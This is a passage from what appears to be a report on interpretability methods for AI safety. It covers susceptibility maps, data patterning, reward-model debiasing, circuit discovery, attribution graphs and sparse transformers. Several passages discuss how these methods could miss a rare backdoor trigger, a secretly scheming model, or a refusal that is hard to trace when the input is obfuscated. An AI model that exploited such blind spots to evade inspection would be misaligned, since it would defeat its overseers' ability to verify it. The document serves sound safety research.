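Wang and colleagues measured sixteen susceptibilities for each token in its context, one for each of sixteen attention heads. They used these numbers as coordinates, so each token became a point in sixteen-dimensional space. Tokens that the heads treat alike lie close together, even if the tokens themselves differ. The researchers took 20,000 examples from each of thirteen kinds of text, including computer code, court opinions, patents and emails, for a total of 260,000 points.

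Sixteen dimensions can't be viewed directly, so they used two methods to simplify the data. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. UMAP, which biologists often use to display gene activity in cells, finds each point's nearest neighbours (45 in this case) and then arranges all the points in two or three dimensions so that neighbours stay together as much as possible.

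No flat map can preserve every distance in sixteen dimensions, and UMAP mainly preserves the short ones, so the map's overall shape and the distances between far-apart groups may mean little. UMAP also spreads points out fairly evenly, even if they are tightly bunched in the original space. If it uses too few neighbours for each point, it can produce clusters that aren't in the data.

To guard against these faults, Wang and colleagues redrew the map with settings that ranged from 15 neighbours to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed any shape that did not appear at every setting. They also checked their main finding about induction with figures that don't depend on UMAP. These precautions make it unlikely that the largest shapes are illusions, but they help less with small ones, because a rare pattern might appear only at certain settings and the rule would discard it.

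### The embryology of a small language model

The map looks like a long, thin snake, which Wang and colleagues call the "rainbow serpent" because they coloured each token by type. It is long because most of the variation runs in one direction. The first principal component accounted for 98.8% of the variance after 900 training steps and 95.2% at the end of training, after about 50,000 steps. Tokens that most heads support lie at one end, and tokens that most heads suppress lie at the other. The heads mostly respond together, and the differences between them account for only the last few percent of the variance.

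Baker and colleagues had found a similar dominant component in the same model and linked it to dividing text into words. The heads tended to support tokens that start a word and suppress those that end one. The network must learn this early because its tokens are often pieces of words, but a safety reviewer would learn little from it.

The colours represent eight types of token, such as numbers, brackets, word endings and repeated phrases. They were mostly jumbled after 9,000 training steps and formed clear stripes by 17,500. The researchers chose the types, but UMAP did not use them to place the points, so the separation reflects differences in how the heads responded.

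The induction circuit appeared on the map as a thickening of the snake. Tokens that complete a repeated phrase moved towards its belly, while word endings lay along its back. The direction from back to belly corresponds to the second principal component. Among the induction tokens, the share of variance along this component rose from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500. The timing matches earlier measurements of the induction heads.

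Baker and colleagues provide a more demanding test. They analysed each layer separately and checked which heads the second component grouped together. In all four seeds, it separated the induction circuit's heads from the rest, even though these heads differed between seeds and the analysis had no information about which they were. The match depends slightly on how one defines the circuit, because the group included a head that attends to the current token. Baker and colleagues count this head as part of the circuit, although it is not part of the standard account.

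However, this component accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. The researchers could recognise the circuit because earlier work had already identified its heads. The third component was harder to interpret because, although three of its five heads were known to help match brackets, the role of at least one of the others was unclear. An unfamiliar and dangerous mechanism might account for an equally small share of the variance, and analysts would have no list of heads to compare it with.

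### The spacing fin

Wang and colleagues then looked for large changes in the map that no earlier study had explained. The most obvious involved spaces. Computer code often contains long runs of spaces, and this model's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, often treats each space as a separate token. By step 9,000, some of these tokens had broken away from the body of the snake. They later rejoined it and formed a projection that Wang and colleagues named the spacing fin.

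The tokens in the fin are spaces and similar characters that follow other spaces. Those further out tend to have more spaces before them, in some cases hundreds. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network probably learned to tell spacing tokens apart and count them, perhaps using many heads, but they cannot say how. The evidence for counting is indirect. The heads' responses change as a run of spaces gets longer, but this might also happen if the network merely assigned a higher probability to another space.

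The fin is a good argument for mapping. Nobody was looking for it, and an analyst searching for a compact circuit could have missed it because no small group of heads obviously produces it. It also shows how much UMAP can magnify a subtle pattern. The fin disappears in a plot of the first three principal components, which account for 98.4% of the variance, so whatever separates it from the body must lie in the remaining 1.6%.

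All four seeds developed a fin, but in two of them the spacing tokens broke away from the body and returned, while in the other two they never broke away. Wang and colleagues did not examine the other seeds closely enough to explain the difference. They note a tension between wanting maps to look alike across seeds and wanting them to reveal real differences. A reviewer would face the same problem, because a difference between two models' maps could be a warning sign or ordinary chance variation in training.

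Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model is tiny, that UMAP can distort distances, and that a different tokeniser might have produced no fin. They suggest that researchers could now study the fin with the methods of circuit research.

### Larger models

Gordon and colleagues relied much less on pictures when they moved to Pythia-14M, using UMAP only to illustrate the results. They removed the variation common to all heads, which would otherwise have obscured everything else, and connected each token to its nearest neighbours. They then searched for groups of tokens with many connections within the group and few to tokens outside it.

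The 510 clusters often reflect what a token does in its context. An asterisk that means multiplication falls into different clusters from one that marks italics, and the opening bracket in *f*(*x*) is separate from the one in a multiple-choice option such as (a). Conversely, "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. An AI model described the clusters, and people reviewed the descriptions. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme fitted more than 90% of the examples.

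Gordon and colleagues offer a theory of why such clusters form. They describe the statistical patterns in text that make one token likely to follow another, and show mathematically that tokens that follow their contexts because of similar patterns should have similar susceptibilities. Two tokens can also fall in the same cluster because the network has not learned the pattern that distinguishes them. A map therefore separates inputs only by patterns the network has learned, so it may help researchers find out what those patterns are.

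About half of the clusters, 259 of 510, matched a feature that sparse autoencoders had found in a larger model, Pythia-70M. This agreement is encouraging because the two methods are so different. The unmatched clusters could be patterns that the autoencoders missed, differences between the two models, or clusters with little meaning. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the figure because they assigned each token to at most one cluster, whereas several features are usually active at once.

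Gordon and colleagues also measured the susceptibilities of tokens from Pythia-14M's clusters in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and found that tokens from the same cluster still tended to be neighbours. But when they searched the larger models for clusters from scratch, they found only 241 to 358. Larger models presumably learn more patterns than Pythia-14M, so the method seems to be losing detail. Gordon and colleagues suggest several causes, including that so many weights are difficult to sample and that a larger number of patterns can blur together. This is a serious problem for safety work, because the largest models most need examining.

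Cost is less of an obstacle. Baker and colleagues spent about $2,000 to measure every attention head in one checkpoint of Pythia-410M, and about $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. Measuring the larger model at twenty checkpoints would therefore cost around $100,000. They estimate that a full developmental analysis typically costs about as much as training the model. They see no practical barrier to analyzing models with ten billion weights, but they don't know whether more sophisticated analysis will reveal the more complex structures that large models presumably contain.

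Researchers have estimated the local learning coefficient for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, but this gives a single number for each model, not a map of its parts. According to Gordon and colleagues, nobody had demonstrated susceptibility analysis on a frontier model as of January 2026. George Wang and Daniel Murfet co-wrote all the susceptibility studies described so far, so work by other groups is especially valuable. Ji and colleagues have since applied such measurements to Pythia-1B alongside circuit methods.

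### Working backwards from structure to data

If a map really reflects how training data shape a network, researchers should be able to use it to change the network in a predictable way. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. They arrange the susceptibilities in a table, also written χ, with a row for each component and a column for each token in its context. For a small change in the data, d*h*, the resulting change in the components' average losses, d*μ*, is approximately

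d*μ* = χ d*h*

Interpretability uses this equation forwards, to learn how the network responds to data. Patterning uses it backwards. The researcher chooses the desired change in the network and solves for the change in the data:

d*h* = χ⁺ d*μ*

Here χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ. There are usually far more tokens than components, so many changes to the data would have the desired effect, and the pseudo-inverse gives the smallest.

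In the earlier example, a head has a susceptibility of −1.33 for one token and +1.33 for another. Suppose the researcher wants to lower the head's average loss by 1 unit. Leaving aside constant factors, the smallest solution is to increase the weight of the first token by 0.375 and reduce the weight of the second by 0.375. Each change lowers the average loss by 0.5.

Some structures respond only weakly to any change in the data, so altering them requires a large intervention. The equation is less reliable for large interventions because it is an approximation for small changes. If a structure doesn't respond at all to the tokens the researchers measured, no reweighting of those tokens can produce the desired change.

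### Speeding up and blocking a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried patterning on the induction circuit in the three-million-weight model. They scored the training tokens along the second principal component, which the earlier studies had linked to the circuit, and selected those with strongly negative scores. In a scientific abstract about an enzyme, these were mostly rare biological terms, each selected only after its first appearance. They then trained new models, four for each setting, in which the selected tokens' contribution to the loss was multiplied by zero, one, two or four.

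When the tokens had zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When the tokens had double or quadruple weight, the heads formed sooner and functioned more strongly. Normally trained models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with quadruple weight often had three. Wang and Murfet measured the heads by their attention patterns as well as by susceptibility, so the result is not circular.

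The experiment supports the claim that the map linked the right data to the right heads, but it is not a very difficult test. Anyone who understood induction heads could have guessed that a network would not learn to repeat phrases if training did not reward it for predicting them. The map's contribution was to select the tokens automatically.

As a further check, Wang and Murfet stunted the growth of the spacing fin by changing the training data, and grew a similar fin for brackets and other delimiters. These results are more interesting in one respect, because they show that researchers can influence a structure when nobody has a mechanistic account of it.

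### Choosing between two rules

In a harder test, Wang and Murfet used a task in which a small transformer must decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested, as (()) is. A network can learn to check the nesting itself, or only to check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. The string ))(( passes the second check but is not correctly nested. The training data contained no such strings, so both rules fit it perfectly, and only the excluded strings could show which rule a network had learned.

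This is a small version of a familiar worry in AI safety, that a model may pass every test and still have learned the wrong thing. To influence the outcome, Wang and Murfet relied on a result about the idealised learner. When two solutions have the same loss, the learner is more likely to arrive at the simpler one, which has the lower local learning coefficient. With *n* training examples, the odds in favour of the simpler solution are roughly *n* to the power of the difference between the two coefficients. For a difference of 1 and 1,000 examples, the odds are about 1,000 to 1.

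They measured susceptibilities in 30 networks that had learned one rule or the other to varying degrees, and looked for examples that affected the two solutions differently. They identified two types of string. The first type was correctly nested apart from an extra pair of closing brackets at the end, and adding more of these strings should raise the coefficient of the nesting rule. The second type had nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, mostly out of order, and adding more of these should raise the coefficient of the counting rule. Both rules reject all of these strings, so the new data contained no direct evidence about which rule was right.

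Wang and Murfet then trained 100 new networks on each dataset and tested them on the excluded strings. A network that had learned to nest would score close to 1, and one that had learned to count would score close to 0. The average score was 0.310 with the original data. Adding the almost-nested strings reduced it to 0.004, and all 100 networks learned to count. Adding strings with almost equal numbers of brackets raised the average to 0.497.

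So the researchers could ensure the wrong rule almost every time, but were much less successful at promoting the right one. The second intervention shifted the results in the predicted direction, but the theory they used to design it did not correctly describe how it worked. It was supposed to raise the counting rule's coefficient, but it lowered both coefficients, and lowered the nesting rule's far more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for the approximation to hold.

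They also knew both rules in advance and had examples of networks that followed each. With a real language model, developers might not know which undesirable rule it could have learned, and would have no model following that rule on which to measure susceptibilities. The experiment shows that training data can shift how a network generalises even when no examples distinguish the rules, but it doesn't show how to use this to prevent an unknown danger.

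### Debiasing a reward model

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. Reward models often prefer longer or more elaborately formatted answers, whether or not they are correct. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to remove this bias from a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, an openly released language model with nine billion weights. The reward model had learned from 74,508 pairs of answers, each labelled with the answer that people or other models preferred.

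The researchers used RM-Bench, a benchmark that compares correct and incorrect answers in different styles. On Easy questions, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the incorrect one, so a model that favours such answers will do well. On Hard questions, the incorrect answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one. On Normal questions, both answers have the same style. The researchers measured how each training pair affected the loss on these three groups, then worked backwards to find pair weights that should raise the loss on Easy questions and lower it on Normal and Hard ones. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the roughly 5% of pairs that received negative weights.

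They also tried a more detailed target with fifteen parts, which separated the questions by subject. These are the average accuracies, in percent, across five seeds:

| Test | Original data | Three-part target | Fifteen-part target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

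With the three-part target, accuracy on Hard questions rose by 14.2 percentage points while accuracy on Easy ones fell by 14.0, so the gap between them shrank from 45 points to 17. The model was much less biased, but not more accurate overall. The improvement on Hard questions was very uneven. Accuracy rose by 36 points on chat questions and barely changed on coding questions.

Simply reducing the weight of pairs in which the preferred answer was longer did far worse. It overshot the target, leaving accuracy on Hard questions above accuracy on Easy ones, and it lowered the score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, by much more. The susceptibilities evidently contained information that answer length did not.

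The most useful part of the study for safety may be the experiment in which Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of an unwanted side effect to particular training data. After the reweighting, accuracy fell from 96% to 52% on the Easy version of RM-Bench questions that sound unsafe but deserve an answer. They suspected that the reweighting had reduced the influence of training pairs in which people preferred a full answer to a short refusal. They found 2,112 such pairs, with an average weight of 0.27, compared with about 0.97 for all pairs. When they reset these weights to 1 and trained again, the drop shrank from 44 points to 13, and the improvement on Hard questions remained.

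The fifteen-part target avoided nearly all of this side effect, but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. Both sets of weights also worked on other models without any new measurements. The three-part weights raised accuracy on Hard questions by 16.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 13.6 points for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from a different model family. The fifteen-part weights produced smaller gains of 8.3, 6.7 and 1.9 points.

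Neither RM-Bench nor RewardBench 2 was a fully independent test of these results, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose their settings. The weight changes were also well outside the range in which the theory applies. The researchers accept this, and treat the theory as a guide to the direction of the change, not its size.

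Measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on B200 chips, and each new target required retraining the model. A rival method, SteerRM, needs no training and suppresses formatting features while the model runs. Its best reported gains on Hard questions were 10.3 points for the main version and 13.2 points for a version that used RM-Bench samples to choose the features, but these gains were on different reward models.

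This study also differs from the earlier ones in that its three or fifteen rows were losses on groups of benchmark questions rather than losses for attention heads. It shows that the basic calculation can be useful for a model with nine billion weights, but not that anyone can map the internal parts of a model that large. A developer could cite it as evidence about how training data affected behaviour, but not about which mechanisms the model contains.

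### What the maps leave out

A map covers only the components that someone measured. Even in their tiny model, Wang and colleagues left out the weights that turn tokens into numbers at the start and numbers into predictions at the end. Maps of larger models will probably omit more, because researchers need a separate set of samples for each component. Baker and colleagues suggest saving money on large models by measuring only some of the attention heads. This may be sensible for research, but the map loses some of the breadth that makes it attractive to a safety reviewer.

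It also covers only the inputs that someone sampled. Suppose a model behaves dangerously after a trigger phrase that occurs once in every million examples of text. A random sample of 780,000, the number Gordon and colleagues used, would have a 46% chance of missing the phrase. Finding it once would hardly help, because one point would not form a cluster. One of the smaller clusters they describe, for dashes between phrases, has 60 members, or about one in 13,000 of the sampled tokens. An analyst could add examples of a trigger, but only one they already suspected.

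All of these samples also came from existing text, so the maps show how a network responds when it predicts what other people wrote. They may not reveal much about the mechanisms it uses when it writes its own answer or carries out a long task. This gap is minor for a model that only predicts text, but it matters more for one that developers have trained further to act as an assistant.

Finally, a map does not explain how a structure computes anything. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) applies susceptibilities to simple idealised computers, whose programs researchers can specify exactly. This may help establish what researchers can learn from the measurements about a known computation, but nobody has a written program for a language model to compare them with.

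Changing the training data does not fill this gap. The experiments show that particular data cause a structure to form, which in Salmon's terms is an etiological explanation, but they do not identify the steps by which the structure then produces behaviour. Wang and Murfet can stunt the spacing fin, but finding out which heads count the spaces, if any do, would require intervening on the heads themselves.

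## Isolating a circuit by experiment

To learn what a particular attention head does, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the network's output. They usually follow a standard procedure, and the classic example is a study of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) set out to explain how the model finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the office, John gave a book to". The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification.

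### The procedure

The researcher first chooses a behaviour and a way to measure it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues used the logit difference, in this case the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives to a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

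The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but this metric ignores every other word it might have produced. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task is only about 80%, presumably because its most likely next token is sometimes neither name. So a circuit found with the logit difference explains how the model chooses between two names, but not why it produces a name at all.

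The next step is to write contrasting prompts, which remove only the information the behaviour depends on. For this task, the researchers used three different names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the office, Sarah gave a book to". The grammar is the same, but neither Alice nor Tom is the obvious answer.

The researcher then interferes with the components. There are several ways to do this:

- Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, which gave noisy results in GPT-2 small.
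- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over the contrasting prompts. This removes information about the particular names but keeps whatever the prompts have in common.
- Patching runs the model on a contrasting prompt, records the component's output, and inserts it while the model processes the original prompt.
- Path patching does the same, but changes only what one component passes directly to another, so it shows which heads supply information to which.

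Components that make a large difference go into the circuit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked backwards, finding the heads that directly affected the output, then the heads that affected those, and so on. Newer methods automate the search, and Barez and colleagues point out weaknesses in three kinds. Removing connections one at a time is slow, and its result depends on the order. Estimating every connection's effect at once is quick but can miss interactions. Training a filter to learn what to remove is sensitive to the training settings.

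Finally, the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and measures the behaviour again. The usual formula for faithfulness is

faithfulness = (circuit score − ablated score) ÷ (full score − ablated score)

where the ablated score is what remains when every component is ablated. Suppose the full network scores 4.0, the circuit alone scores 3.4, and the ablated score is 0. Faithfulness is then 3.4 ÷ 4.0, or 85%. If the ablated score were 1.0, it would be 2.4 ÷ 3.0, or 80%, because the circuit gets no credit for what the network can do without it.

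Faithfulness can exceed 100%, for instance if the circuit leaves out heads that work against the right answer. Because the scores are averages, a circuit can also look faithful when it overshoots on some prompts and fails on others.

### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 of the model's 144 heads, and its main steps are fairly easy to follow:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where.
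2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next group of heads away from "John".
3. These last heads, called name movers, attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The researchers tested these descriptions separately. For example, they calculated what a name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

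Some of the heads in the first step are induction heads. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, these heads predicted the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, but here they mainly signal the position of the first "John". A component's best-known function therefore does not reliably predict what it does in another circuit.

The circuit on its own achieved 87% of the full model's score. But faithfulness can be high even when a circuit leaves out much of what the network uses. If a network had two identical mechanisms, either of which could do the whole task, a circuit containing just one of them would be perfectly faithful.

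Wang, Variengien and colleagues therefore added two more tests. Completeness means the circuit and the full network still behave alike after the researcher removes the same components from both. In the example, removing the known mechanism would reduce the circuit's score from 4.0 to 0 but leave the network's at 4.0, showing that the circuit omits the other mechanism. Minimality means every component in the circuit matters under some condition. Removing part of one mechanism has no effect while the other is working, so the researcher has to disable the other first.

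GPT-2 small has backup components of this kind. When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Ablation alone would therefore have hidden the name movers' role. The researchers called the eight most influential of these other heads "backup name movers". Only four of the eight had closely resembled name movers before the ablation.

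Even with the backups included, the circuit failed the hardest completeness test. It did well when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found one that made the circuit's score differ from the model's by 3.09, nearly as much as the model's entire original score. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backups or the heads that work against the right answer. It was a worse explanation, because it was much easier to prove incomplete, but it did better on faithfulness. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit.

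The circuit did help predict a failure. Since the model finds the answer by looking for the repeated name, repeating the other name should confuse it. When the researchers inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. However, some of the heads also attended to the second "Mary", a behavior the original analysis did not cover. The researchers also admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

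A good circuit experiment shows that certain components help cause a behaviour on the tested inputs, but not what they do on other inputs or what the rest of the network does. In this study, the rest of the network included the MLPs. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together destroyed the behaviour, and the researchers left the MLPs' role for later work. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and warn that components outside it may handle unusual situations. Those are often the situations that a safety case most needs to cover.

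### Attribution graphs

An attention head or MLP usually does many unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of these components is a coarse explanation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) instead builds circuits out of features, which are directions in a network's activity that researchers link to concepts. It uses a replacement model, a copy of the network that replaces the MLPs with parts that are easier to understand.

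The new part, called a cross-layer transcoder, learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The attention heads stay as they were. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features.

On a test that left out easy prompts, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only 50% of the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms that correct for the differences between the two, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute that output in a different way.

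Once these things are fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions. For example, an earlier feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a later one contributes 1.5. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows running from the prompt to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the less important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

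In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those prompts. They describe the examples as existence proofs that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts.

In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first activated features for Texas and then combined them with features for capitals to reach "Austin", although the graph also showed a more direct route from "Dallas" to the answer. The researchers checked this in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt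 about Oakland changed the answer to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, since the explanation predicted that specific wrong answer.

Other checks gave less consistent results. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate total. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if both last digits were 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

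Across many pairs of features, the influence in the graphs correlated at 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. But when the researchers made the same change in the replacement model and the original model, the results matched reasonably well one layer later and then diverged in later layers. Some apparent confirmations also follow automatically from how the interventions work, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

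The original method holds attention patterns fixed and cannot explain why a head attends where it does, so it fails on the induction circuit. When "Aunt" appears again after an earlier "Aunt Sally", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction of "Sally", but omits the matching step that made this possible.

Another failure has more direct consequences for safety. When asked in scrambled spelling to write malware, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. But at the scrambled words, the graph consisted almost entirely of error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. Attackers often use strange inputs, and a transcoder is likely to do worst on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

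### How the method has developed

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. OpenMOSS, another research group, has gone further by replacing the attention layers as well as the MLPs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, now offers the group's graphs for a model with 1.7 billion weights. Outside researchers can make their own graphs with *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), a software library tested on models with up to 14 billion weights. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the approach to an image-generating model.

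Recent work has also found problems with the features themselves. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it most. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seemed to represent the colour green. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to concern the numerical codes for colours on web pages.

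The team then assembled ten groups of similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the one feature in each group that affected the model's behaviour on a given prompt. On their scale, 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0.5. With only the usual passages of text, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding information about which tokens each feature promotes and which later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. The team made the groups difficult on purpose, but the result should worry anyone who relies on a feature's label, including developers who cite features in their risk reports.

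*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at a 2026 conference, makes the more fundamental criticism that a transcoder can produce the right outputs while giving a wrong explanation of how the network computes them. In a toy network whose workings the researchers knew, a transcoder turned a calculation with several steps into a sum of one-step calculations. The usual pressure to keep few features active encouraged this mistake. There is preliminary evidence of the same problem in real language models.

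This fault doesn't obviously undermine the Dallas example, because it hides intermediate steps and the Dallas graph revealed one. It is a bigger problem for claims that a step is absent. If a graph shows no steps between a question and an answer, a reviewer can't conclude that the model used none.

### Training networks to have small circuits

OpenAI researchers have tried to avoid replacement models by training networks that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on computer code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

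The researchers tested the models on 20 simple Python coding tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that achieved a loss of 0.15, which is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They held everything outside the circuit at its average over the whole training distribution, which is a harder test than averaging over similar prompts. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with a similar overall loss.

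The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Each node is a single neuron or channel, which is much smaller than an attention head. An early MLP produces one signal that marks any opening quotation mark and another that indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the prediction.

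Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues expected that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full model did make mistakes on long nested lists, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. This is better evidence than a high faithfulness score, because it shows that the explanation holds for inputs the researchers did not use to find the circuit.

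Jacob Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, largely reproduced the finding that sparse networks have smaller circuits, but showed that the search for them can give misleading results. He invented a nonsense task in which the model should write "is" after a man's name and an action, and "when" after a woman's name and an action, instead of the usual "he" and "she". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, while a real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. In other circuits, some nodes played a different role than in the full network.

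Drori's most troubling result involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged him". In all the examples he used to find the circuit, the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the pronoun to the first person's gender, or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. He ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs met the target. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the resulting circuits almost always failed because they had reproduced the model's earlier answers by following a different rule.

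Drori attributes the problem to the search method, not to sparse training. He ablated components by setting them to zero, and suspects that setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits. So his results do not show that OpenAI's circuits are wrong, and the bracket circuit's successful predictions make it unlikely that the circuit is just an artifact of the search. One reader of his post suggested ablating many different subsets of the components outside a circuit, because a search that always ablates all of them together can choose a circuit for which the resulting errors happen to cancel out.

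Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability, which is a bigger obstacle to using them in practice. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse networks ever to match the most capable models, so they also train a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two networks' internal activity. In an early test, they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary network, which became much more likely to use the other mark.

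They suggest doing this for a narrow set of inputs related to deception or refusal, and think the result could be valuable in a safety case. That would take much less work than explaining a whole model, but Drori's pronoun circuits show the danger of relying on a narrow set of examples.

### Leo Gao's case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, who led the sparse-transformer work, argues in his essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should aim to fully understand how neural networks work. Some researchers have turned instead to methods with quicker practical benefits.

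He gives two main reasons. First, understanding a mechanism can settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model is secretly scheming. He compares this to finding a software fault with a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the program as it runs, instead of adding print statements and guessing from the output. Second, he expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, and developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

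Gao sees the sparse circuits as evidence of progress. The indirect-object circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLPs unexplained. He says his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is not entirely fair, because his team trained new networks to be understandable, while the earlier researchers had to explain an existing one.

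Gao acknowledges that neurons picked at random from a sparse network are much harder to understand than those in the published circuits. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of interpretability that he knows of, so researchers have to measure their progress with weaker ones. He also accepts that full understanding may be impossible. Later work is somewhat more encouraging about individual connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the weights remaining in a sparse network can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary networks.

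Gao next wants to build an understandable network comparable to GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. He hopes studying it would reveal recurring patterns that make larger models easier to explain. He also sees promise in approaches other than circuits, including singular learning theory, the mathematics behind the local learning coefficient.

One reader replied that no one could keep all the details of a modern AI system in mind, and that answering even a single question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network made the answer wrong. The reader had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of backup components and attention heads that work against the right answer.

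This objection is convincing against any claim that circuits can provide certainty, including proof that a model has no dangerous mechanism. It does less to weaken Gao's case for doing the research. A debugger is useful to programmers who have never read the whole program, and the bracket circuit let researchers predict a fault in networks they mostly did not understand.

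## Whether different analysts find the same circuit

Suppose a developer offers a circuit as evidence about a model, and a reviewer repeats the search with the same weights and software but finds a different circuit. One of them may have made a mistake, or the evidence may fit both circuits equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. Differences between training runs can't explain the mismatch, because both analysts studied the same network.

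### Every explanation of a tiny network

Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would determine a single value for each of its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied this idea to explanations. They trained networks small enough for a computer to list every possible circuit, and checked whether only one explanation would meet the usual standards of interpretability research.

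The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. There are several ways to compute this. For example, the network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". To explain the network, an analyst has to identify which method it uses and which neurons carry it out.

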